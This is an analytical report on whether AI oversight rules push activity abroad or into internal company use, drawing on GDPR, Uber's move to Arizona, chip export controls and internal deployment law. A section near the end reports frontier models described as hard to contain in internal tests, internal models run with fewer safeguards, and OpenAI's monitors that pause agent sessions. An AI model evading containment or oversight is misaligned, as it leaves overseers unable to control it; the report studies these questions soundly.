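The French advantage shrinks from about 80% to 50% after accounting for people's clicks on cookie banners. A cookie banner is an approval step, and most people approve without much thought. If clerks approve payments the same way, *s*, the share of harm that remains after approval, will be high.

This evidence suggests that suppliers of AI agents would limit step-by-step approval to the countries that require it. Forecasters should expect spillover close to zero after the first few months when suppliers can apply a duty country by country.

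### Firms that stopped, shrank or shut Europeans out

Some products disappeared. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to exit, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. The losses included some apps that people would have used, since the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

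An app leaving the store counts as leakage only if the same use of data resumes where the law does not apply. Its European users may have switched to another app, which also had to comply.

Investment in technology ventures also fell after the GDPR, according to research by Jia and others that Demirer and colleagues cite. Some of that money may have gone to American start-ups instead, but a fall in European deals doesn't show this. Even if investors did move their capital to the United States, the GDPR would still apply to those start-ups once they had European users.

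Websites covered by the GDPR lost visitors too. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, Miller, Schmitt and Skiera (2024) followed 6,286 websites and estimated that after 18 months, weekly visits to covered sites were 10% lower than they would have been without the regulation. The smallest tenth lost 21% and the largest tenth 9%, while about a quarter of all the sites gained visits. Some traffic may therefore have moved from small sites to larger ones that the GDPR also covered.

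Similarly, websites cut their connections to Google and to other suppliers of web technology, but they cut the others more, so Google's market share rose. A uniform rule can shift business from small suppliers to large ones without moving any of it beyond the regulator's reach, and researchers who looked only at small suppliers could mistake this shift for displacement.

A few foreign firms withdrew. When the GDPR took effect, major American news outlets blocked European readers, and a company sold a tool called GDPR Shield that did the same for smaller websites, according to Project DISCO's *The EU's GDPR*. Like the software seller who earns too little in a country to pay for compliance there, a Midwestern newspaper earns very little from readers in Belgium, so blocking them was cheaper than hiring a privacy lawyer.

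### Facebook's change of contract

Facebook took most of its users out of the GDPR's reach while continuing to serve them. Until 2018, all users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with Facebook Ireland. The GDPR covers firms established in the EU wherever their users live, so it would have protected all of these users. In April 2018, Facebook confirmed that it would move its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to contracts with its American company, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*.

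The change affected 1.52 billion of Facebook's 2.1 billion users. About 370 million Europeans stayed with the Irish company, and moving them would have been pointless because the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company is based. Measured in user accounts, leakage from this change was 100%, because every account that left the GDPR's reach continued outside it.

The GDPR is the most plausible cause of the change, because LinkedIn made the same one in the same month and both companies faced the new 4% fines. Facebook said it was reacting to the wording that EU law requires in privacy notices, and that it applied the same protections everywhere. The change did not require moving anything physical, and Facebook was trying to hire more than 100 people in Ireland at the time.

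The users' loss is harder to measure. If Facebook kept its promise, it handled their data much as before, and *d*, the relative harm of a displaced unit, was close to one. But users could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts, so their protection now depended on a company policy that Facebook could change. The privacy researcher Michael Veale also pointed out that American law gave Facebook more freedom with data such as browsing histories.

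After Brexit, Facebook followed Google in doing the same with its British users, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Facebook's UK users shift from remit of Dublin HQ* (2020). That move had a different cause, and its effect was smaller because British law still mirrored the GDPR.

A supplier of AI agents could do what Facebook did if an oversight rule covered everything a domestic supplier does, including its work for customers abroad. A French company whose agents pay bills for Brazilian firms could quickly reassign those contracts to a subsidiary in Delaware. Reassigning its French customers' contracts would not avoid the rule if it also applied to suppliers abroad that serve customers in France. Forecasts of displacement could therefore consider what share of a supplier's covered activity is for foreigners, which was 80% for Facebook.

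### Choosing a regulator inside the EU

A company can also stay under the GDPR and look for a more convenient regulator. In cross-border cases, the lead regulator is the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases.

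The GDPR did not bring most of these companies to Ireland. Facebook set up its Irish subsidiary in 2008 and benefited from the country's low corporate tax. But the law gave companies a reason to make sure their Irish offices counted as their main establishment. In January 2019, the French regulator was able to fine Google €50 million because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question. That same week, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, a change it had announced the month before.

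Critics, including some other European regulators, say that Ireland has been slow and lenient with companies that matter to its economy. The Irish regulator replies that the cases are large and novel, and that it has issued several of the biggest GDPR fines. Two of those fines partly support the critics. In December 2020, the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million. It raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 only after the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, told it to reconsider. In 2023, it fined Meta €1.2 billion after the Board overruled its decision not to impose a fine.

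A company that chooses Ireland as its EU base is still subject to the same law, so the choice is not displacement. If a lead regulator is lenient, more harm survives among firms that are officially covered, and that harm is counted in *s*. The Board's power to overrule the Irish regulator limited what companies could gain from choosing Ireland, though both cases took years.

### Which responses count as displacement

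| What happened | Kind of response | Effect on the leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| European firms stored and computed less | Compliance, or activity that stopped | Covered activity fell, with no figure for any rise elsewhere |
| Richer countries with transfer rules gained data centres | A move inward | None: activity came under the rule |
| Uncovered websites cut their connections for a few months | Spillover | Negative at first, then about zero |
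| Developers withdrew apps, and American news sites blocked Europeans | Exit | Covered activity fell, with no known rise elsewhere |
| Facebook and LinkedIn moved non-European users to American contracts | Displacement | 100% of the accounts that moved |
| Google put its Irish company in charge of European data | Choice of regulator | None: the GDPR still applied |

No study has combined these responses into one leakage rate for the GDPR, which would be difficult because they are measured in different units, such as gigabytes of storage, apps and Facebook accounts. The only clear displacement involved non-European customers of European firms, where the law has a gap. Researchers have not found a comparable shift in services to Europeans, although nobody has tracked the multinationals' data well enough to rule one out.

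### How enforcement changed the response

Firms can also stay where they are and ignore the law. Five of the non-EU countries that Yu and colleagues studied require consent before tracking, much as the EU does: Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea. Web users there still encountered far more trackers than users in Germany or Spain. In South Korea, 76% of popular local sites connected to at least one tracker and only 2% showed a cookie banner.

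Enforcement may explain the difference. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling €3 billion, to firms that used data without a sufficient legal basis. Yu and colleagues list no major enforcement actions in India, Singapore or South Africa, and say Brazil's mostly concern data breaches. But both countries they class as strong enforcers are in the EU, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of fines from the effect of the GDPR's wording or the size of the European market.

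Demirer and colleagues came closer to separating them by comparing EU countries, which all have the same law. Firms in countries with stricter regulators reduced their storage by a further 6 percentage points in the second year. This is the expected direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. They also measured strictness using a survey of how firms saw their regulators in 2008, ten years before the GDPR took effect.

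Weak enforcement reduces displacement as well as compliance, because a firm that expects no penalty gains nothing by moving. If a government passes the example rule and sees no agents leave, firms may be complying or they may be ignoring the rule. To find out which, the government would have to check whether people were approving payments. If it then began to fine firms, compliance and displacement might both increase in the same year, and the leakage rate could rise or fall.

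When enforcement is strong, the outcome depends on whom the rule covers. Facebook responded to the threat of large fines by moving the users it could legally move out of the GDPR's reach, while its European users stayed under the law. An oversight rule that covers domestic customers wherever the supplier is based should produce a similar split among large suppliers, who would comply or withdraw at home and move only their foreign business. The GDPR evidence is much less informative about individuals who run their own agents, since the GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal use of data.

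## Checking for moves to other countries

To check a claim that AI is leaving a country because of its rules, a reader should first find out whether the developer, the computing, the testing, the product or the user has left. Each kind of move shows up in different records. The example rule applies to users established in the country, so most of these moves would not take an agent outside it.

| What may have moved | Where to look | Would the example rule still apply? |
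|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company registers, job listings, founders' announcements | Yes: the agent's users are where they were |
| Computing | Data-centre contracts, chip shipments | Yes: the location of the software makes no difference |
| Testing | Test permits, incident reports | Only to tests by firms in the country |
| Product | Lists of supported countries, release notes | Yes, but there is no agent left to supervise |
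| User | Subsidiaries' accounts, billing addresses | No, if the business that uses the agent is really abroad |

### Testing: Uber's cars in Arizona

In mid-December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving cars, each with an employee at the wheel who could take over. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, but Uber refused to apply for one. It argued that the permit applied only to cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, which its prototypes could not yet do, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*.

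California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registration of 16 cars. A day later, Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

The permit cost only $150, so the fee cannot explain the move. But permit holders also had to report crashes and how often a person had to take over from the software, and California published those reports. Uber may have wanted to keep its figures private, or to avoid admitting that its cars were autonomous in the legal sense.

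Uber's leakage rate was close to 100%, since the tests that stopped in California resumed in Arizona. Twenty other companies, including Tesla and Google, were following California's rules at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (2016). So one company in 21 left. That count leaves out any company that chose Arizona from the start because of California's rules. Uber later applied for a California permit and received it in March 2017, although most of its tests stayed in Arizona.

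On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The employee at the wheel was watching a phone. The board named that inattention as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight of the tests.

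Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had welcomed Uber's cars in 2016, suspended the company's tests eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona programme in May 2018.

The crash is better evidence about *s*, the share of harm that remains under supervision, than about *d*, the relative harm of a displaced unit. A person was supervising the car but was not looking at the road for most of those 5.6 seconds. One crash cannot establish that *d* was high, and a Californian permit would also have allowed a car with a single inattentive employee in it. California's reports might have shown earlier how often Uber's staff had to take over, but it is unknown whether that would have changed anything.

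The two states still have different rules. Under a 2021 Arizona statute, a company that wants to run cars with nobody inside must file a statement that the cars meet the law's conditions and a plan for how police should deal with them. California requires separate permits for tests with a driver, tests without one and general use. A company that charges for driverless rides there also needs permission from the state's utilities commission.

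Driverless services now run in both Arizona and California. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not get permission to charge for them throughout San Francisco until 2023. Arizona may well have got the service sooner because its rules were lighter. By late 2025, however, Waymo had more cars in California than in Arizona, because a company has to operate in San Francisco to serve passengers there.

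California's decisions have also reduced activity in Arizona, an effect called negative leakage. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Within days, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every state, including Arizona. The case involved the same two states and the same technology as Uber's move.

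### Computing: Chinese laboratories and rented chips

The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Chinese AI companies have responded partly by renting time on those chips abroad, often in Southeast Asia. For years the controls depended on where a chip went rather than who used it. A customer in Shenzhen could therefore log in and use a chip in Johor, Malaysia, that fully complied with the controls, as an investment fund's founder put it in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

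The amount of computing involved is uncertain. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

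American officials changed the test for export controls on advanced chips in two steps, from the chips' location to the customer's nationality. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), told exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. This did not cover chips that a Chinese company rented from another owner, until a new rule on 19 November extended licensing to them. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

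The rule applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100, the Nvidia chip that most laboratories used in 2023, is rated at about 15,800.

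12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An operator can't stay below that threshold by spreading the work over several linked sites, because the rule counts the sites together. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so some of this computing may lawfully continue until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

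A week before the new rule, Chinese companies were trying to rent more computing capacity abroad because they expected tighter controls, three people told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Moonshot also asked about data centres in Europe, mainly to run its models rather than train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The new rule would still apply there. Moonshot now expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing capacity abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

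This is good evidence that computing can cross borders, but almost no evidence of how firms respond to oversight rules. A laboratory that rents chips in Thailand wants equipment it cannot lawfully buy at home. It would gain the full value of that equipment, so it will accept a lot of expense and legal risk. A firm under the example rule already has its agent and could save only the cost of approvals, but using a server in Thailand would not avoid that cost.

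The case is more useful to people who write rules. A rule based on where equipment is located gives companies a reason to use the same equipment elsewhere, and the US government took about four years to move from that test to one based on the customer.

### Product: agents that reached Europe late

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser to fill in forms and place orders, to subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Europe would "unfortunately, take a while". A month later Operator reached Britain, Japan, India and most other places where ChatGPT was available. OpenAI said it was still working on making it available in the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, was also unavailable in those countries when it launched in July 2025, but OpenAI released it there within weeks.

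OpenAI did not say which law, if any, was responsible. The AI Act's oversight duties are an unlikely cause, since they were then more than a year from taking effect and do not bind Switzerland. Data protection law looks more plausible, but Britain's was nearly the same as the EU's, and Britain got Operator in February. OpenAI may simply have sent the whole region through one slower legal review.

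In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open their products to competitors. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Most of them were writing and image tools rather than agents, and the law is about competition, so the delay is not evidence about how oversight rules affect where agents are deployed.

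The list of countries where a product is unavailable helps explain why. In January 2026, Google launched an agent that browses the web inside Chrome, for US subscribers only. The agent was unavailable in Britain and Japan as well as the EU, so its absence from the EU doesn't show that EU rules were the cause. A company that starts in its home market and expands later may have no legal problem.

All of these are withdrawals or, more precisely, delays. They add to leakage only if people who had to wait turned to an unsupervised agent that the rule didn't cover.

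### User: Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on their personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy and restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of one's data, and an age check.

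The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries during the block, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In their first paper, they found that the Italians' output fell sharply for two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that get around internet blocks, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a person's traffic through a server in another country. In a later version with many more programmers, they found that experienced programmers slowed down on routine tasks, while beginners briefly produced more.

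The loss of output is therefore uncertain. The turn to VPNs is more relevant here because it suggests that some people regained access within days. But the researchers measured interest in these tools, not how many ChatGPT conversations resumed, so their work does not provide a leakage rate.

The episode does show how counting users by internet address can mislead. Someone in Milan who connects through a server in Zurich appears to be in Switzerland. An analyst who sorted ChatGPT's users this way would have seen Italian use collapse and Swiss use rise, although nobody had moved and Italian law still protected the same people. Billing addresses would have located paying customers more reliably.

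Italians had lost the whole service, so they had a strong reason to get round the block. The example rule would let users keep their agents and add only a minute or two to each payment. A VPN would also help them less if the supplier turned on approval based on the customer's billing address. A business with accounts to audit could get a foreign billing address by setting up a subsidiary, but then it would actually be moving the work.

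### Developer: the creator of OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, in November 2025. It spread very quickly. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and moved to San Francisco, while OpenClaw passed to an independent foundation, according to Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026). He had lived in both Vienna and London, so he left the UK as well as Austria.

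Many Europeans blamed the move on European regulation, and Steinberger encouraged that view. He called Europe "too negative" and "over-regulated" in a post on X that more than two million people viewed, according to OMR's *OpenAI vs. Meta, Anthropic & Europe*. But when he announced the move on his blog, steipete, he did not mention regulation. He wrote that he wanted to build an agent his mother could use and needed the newest models and research to do it. He had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to build another.

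Money and access to computing were also reasons to choose California. OpenClaw's servers were costing Steinberger up to $10,000 a month, Meta was courting him too, and OpenAI's offer was probably worth at least six figures, according to Fortune (2026). That October he said he had used $10 million worth of tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for, in one month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). That is a thousand times his highest monthly server bill, and very few European employers could have offered him anything close to it.

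Other Austrians gave similar explanations. OMR reports that the investor Andreas Schwarzenbrunner blamed Austria and the European Commission for not giving Steinberger capital and computing power. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes that the United States often looks like the only choice for founders who want to raise serious money, hire aggressively and move quickly. He incorporated his own holding company in Delaware.

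Steinberger would probably have left for OpenAI even if the EU had repealed the AI Act in January 2026, because OpenAI would still have had the unreleased models, the computing power and the money. He may well dislike European rules, though, and they may have made him readier to leave.

The evidence that regulation prompted a move is stronger for Bird, a Dutch company whose software handles businesses' messages to their customers. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, told Reuters in February 2025 that Bird was mostly leaving Europe because regulation there would "block true innovation", according to Slashdot's summary of the story. He also cited the growing share of Bird's customers in the Americas and Asia. The company kept an office in Lithuania and its tax base in the Netherlands, according to Tech Issues Today.

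Neither move displaced any agents. Someone in Graz who ran OpenClaw before February 2026 could still run it afterwards under the same Austrian and EU law.

### Choosing among EU sandboxes

A company can also stay in the EU and look for the member state that suits it best. The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes for supervised tests of AI systems before they go on sale. The July amendment postponed the original deadline of August 2026. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) warns that national authorities may run the sandboxes and interpret the Act differently, which could tempt companies into "sandbox arbitrage".

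Suppose one authority tells the supplier of a hiring agent that a weekly review of rejected applicants is enough human oversight, while another expects someone to review every rejection. The supplier would prefer the first. Authorities in other countries must take the first authority's written report on the tests into account, so its lenient reading could spread to other countries along with the product. A company that follows its sandbox's guidance in good faith also can't be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox.

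Ahern also has the opposite worry, that companies might not want to use the sandboxes at all. Participation is voluntary, the authority cannot relax the Act's requirements, and a company that completes the programme gets no presumption that its product complies. Companies may also fear for their trade secrets. Because the sandboxes offer so little, few companies will choose a country for its sandbox alone, though a start-up already deciding between Madrid and Vienna might take it into account.

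Like the choice of Ireland under the GDPR, a choice of sandbox is not displacement, because the company remains under the AI Act.

### Whether oversight rules caused these moves

Of these moves, only Uber's resulted from a rule about supervising autonomous machines and took the same activity to a place without that rule. But Uber already had a person in every car, so the dispute was over a permit and public reports.

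The lack of other cases is weak evidence that oversight rules don't displace agents. The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply, so no company has had to choose between complying with them and leaving. A company could move before they apply, much as the Chinese laboratories acted early when they rushed to rent chips, but Steinberger's announcement and OpenAI's delays in Europe give little sign of that.

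Distance will not stop many firms from moving. Uber left California within a day of losing its registrations, and some Italians apparently regained access to ChatGPT within a week. Whether a move takes the activity outside the rule matters more. Uber's move did, because California's rule applied only within the state, and its test fleet had hardly any customers to lose. A shop's refund agent would stay under the rule after a move unless the shop gave up its customers there.

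If the example rule came into force, a forecaster should look first at multinationals' own purchasing, which is the closest equivalent to Uber's fleet. Uber left California over a $150 permit and some reports, while twenty other companies stayed. Approvals could cost a firm with a busy agent €120,000 a year, so more firms would want to leave than in California, but only those with work that a foreign subsidiary could do would gain by leaving. News that a founder has emigrated or that a company has rented servers abroad should barely change the forecast.

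## Checking for moves into internal company use

If a rule applies only to AI that companies sell or release, a company can avoid it without leaving the country by keeping an agent for its own work, which researchers call internal deployment. The example rule doesn't have this gap, but many real laws have at least some duties that apply only when a company releases its AI.

An AI developer might keep an unreleased model for its own research, and an ordinary company might run back-office agents on a model it rents. The developer gives up sales by not releasing its model, but a retailer with a purchasing agent gives up none because it never planned to sell the agent.

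### What a developer saves and loses by not selling

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced systems that had not met its requirements. It defines "deploy" as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the ban therefore would not apply to a system that never leaves the company. The developer would still have to hand over code and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know that the system existed.

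A rule like this makes selling a model more expensive without making internal use cheaper, and a developer can normally do both at once. If a release costs €20 million in tests and paperwork and brings in €500 million of profit, the developer will release the model.

An oversight rule is more likely to push a developer towards internal use when computing power is scarce, because a chip that serves customers can't also run the developer's experiments. Suppose a chip earns €30,000 a year from customers and would be worth €28,000 in research. If a rule adds €3,000 a year to the cost of each chip that serves customers, the chip earns only €27,000, and the developer does better to move some chips to research. If research were worth only €20,000 per chip, the rule would change nothing. A one-off report before release would hardly affect this comparison, but a duty that applies to every action would,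 because customers who have to pay clerks to approve the agent's payments will pay less for the agent.

A developer that doesn't sell its model also gives up customers' reports of faults and the revenue that its investors expect. It can recover some of that revenue by selling the model's work instead. For example, a laboratory could use an internal agent to design a drug and sell the drug. Rules triggered by access to the model would not apply to that sale, so the developer may lose much less profit by staying out of the market than the missing subscription revenue suggests.

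### What four sets of rules require for internal use

The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, although Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. The argument is fairly simple for AI systems, because the Act applies to those that a provider puts into service, and it defines that phrase to include supply for the provider's own use.

For the models inside those systems, the Act's scope article mentions only placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, a model also counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal agents would meet this condition, as Kwon and Casper note, because an agent needs tools and access to company systems before it can do any work. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product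 or service for others. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always have to meet the relevant duties, and a leading laboratory's best unreleased model would very likely fall into that category. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding, so a developer could still dispute all of this.

A developer could also claim the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models.

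The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents. But they must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. If such a model counts as on the market under recital 97, its developer would seem to have to submit the detailed report too, which gives developers a reason to contest the recital.

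California's SB 53 is more explicit about internal use. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys one. Large developers have separate duties for internal use, starting with a published safety framework that explains how they manage the catastrophic risks it creates, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and normally send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

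The law doesn't define "extensively". The law also concerns disasters, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An internal agent's payment to the wrong supplier is far below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as California's law. It also requires developers to register with the state and to report most incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York will learn from registration which developers exist, but not which systems they run internally, according to Kwon and Casper.

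Both states also let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February. By March it could be much more capable, even though the company classed each change as minor.

In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord. The text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) commits each company to controls on its models "during training and deployment", an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the commitments start in training, a company can't avoid them by keeping a model for internal use. But they are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and Basu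 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

| Rules | Do they cover a developer's internal use? | Main duties for internal use | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably | Assess systemic risks, report serious incidents | Regulators get a description of procedures, and perhaps a detailed report |
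| SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Manage catastrophic risks, send regular summaries | The published framework, but not the summaries |
| RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | As in California, plus registration | The published framework, but not the summaries |
| White House accord | Yes, through its controls on training | Controls, internal checks, outside audit, board committee | Whatever companies choose to publish |

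None of these provisions requires a person to approve each action of a developer's internal research agent. A developer that keeps its model internal therefore avoids, at most, some disclosure and assessment. These are a far smaller burden than the approvals that an agent taking many actions would need under the example rule.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal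 tests.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right that much of the danger can remain when AI is used only inside a company. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including versions that comply with any request, and let them change code or launch training runs. An outside customer's agent rarely has such access. The relative harm of a displaced unit, *d*, could therefore be well above one for a developer's research agents.

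OpenAI has nevertheless stopped internal work several times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, then added a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done so far and can pause the session, after which the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI thus applied a form of human oversight to its own staff's agents, one that requires a person's attention only when something looks wrong.

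In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

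OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out separate controls for research, internal deployment and release. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is describing its own conduct, but the account is fairly specific and includes some embarrassing details.

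### Why developers hold models back

Mills's sources gave safety as the reason, and OpenAI's pauses are consistent with that. But the sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. A company also has an obvious reason to describe a commercial decision as a cautious one, though that is less of a problem here because the account came mainly from staff, some of whom feared that executives would put profits first and release too much.

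Competition can push a developer to sell its best model or to keep it for internal use. Selling the model earns money, but using it to build the next one may put the developer further ahead of its rivals. Kwon and Casper argue that this advantage gives companies strong incentives to keep some uses internal. They don't show that any company withheld a particular model for this reason.

Computing costs are a weaker explanation for the current debate. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A developer would have to pay for that extra computing whether or not it released the model. Scarce chips could still make research more attractive than sales, but neither company gave that as its reason.

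None of these sources shows that regulation caused a developer to keep a model internal. California's law gives developers little reason to do so, because the system card they usually publish with a new model can also serve as the transparency report it requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of the company's internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company that did this would be unlikely to keep a model internal to avoid regulation.

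Where a developer withholds a model helps show why it did so. If it sells the model in Texas but not in a state with a strict release rule, regulation is a plausible cause, although the developer would be withdrawing from one market rather than moving the model into internal use. If it withholds the model everywhere, a rule in one state is an unlikely cause unless that state accounts for a large part of its sales.

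### When an ordinary company's agents stay covered

A retailer or a bank would have more to gain from a gap in the rules for internal use. Suppose a law required only the firms that sell agents to build in an approval step. If each approval takes 1.5 minutes of staff time at €40 an hour, as assumed earlier, it costs €1. A company that could build and maintain its own agent without the step for an extra €60,000 a year would save money above 5,000 approvals a month. At 10,000 a month, it would save €60,000 a year after paying for the agent, and it would keep all its customers. Building the agent would also cost less than most moves abroad, and hardly anyone outside the company would notice.

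The AI Act doesn't have this gap, because a company that replaced a purchased hiring agent with its own would become the new agent's provider as well as its deployer, and take on more duties. Besides recruitment, the Act's high-risk list includes decisions on promotion and dismissal, the monitoring and evaluation of workers, and the allocation of tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The list probably covers a delivery company's agent that gives the best jobs to drivers who have been fastest in the past, but probably not one that gives each job to the nearest driver.

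Other laws already protect workers from some unsupervised decisions. The GDPR restricts letting software alone make decisions that significantly affect a person, so an employer generally can't let an agent reject job applicants with nobody involved. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is closer to the example rule, because it requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who finds work through a platform, such as a food courier. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers work done in the EU wherever the platform is based, so a platform can't avoid it by moving the decision to an office abroad.

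Agents that pay suppliers or delete old files were already outside the Act's oversight duties, so a company that runs them internally has not moved them to a less regulated setting.

### Employees who use tools their employer has not approved

A company may comply with an oversight rule by banning agents or making them slow to use, and its staff may then switch to personal accounts. Surveys show that use of unapproved AI tools is common, though their estimates vary.

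- KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.
- Microsoft commissioned a survey of about 2,000 British employees, published in October 2025, in which 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so every week.
- BlackFog, a security company, published a survey of 2,000 workers at larger British and American firms in January 2026, in which 49% used AI tools that their employer had not approved.

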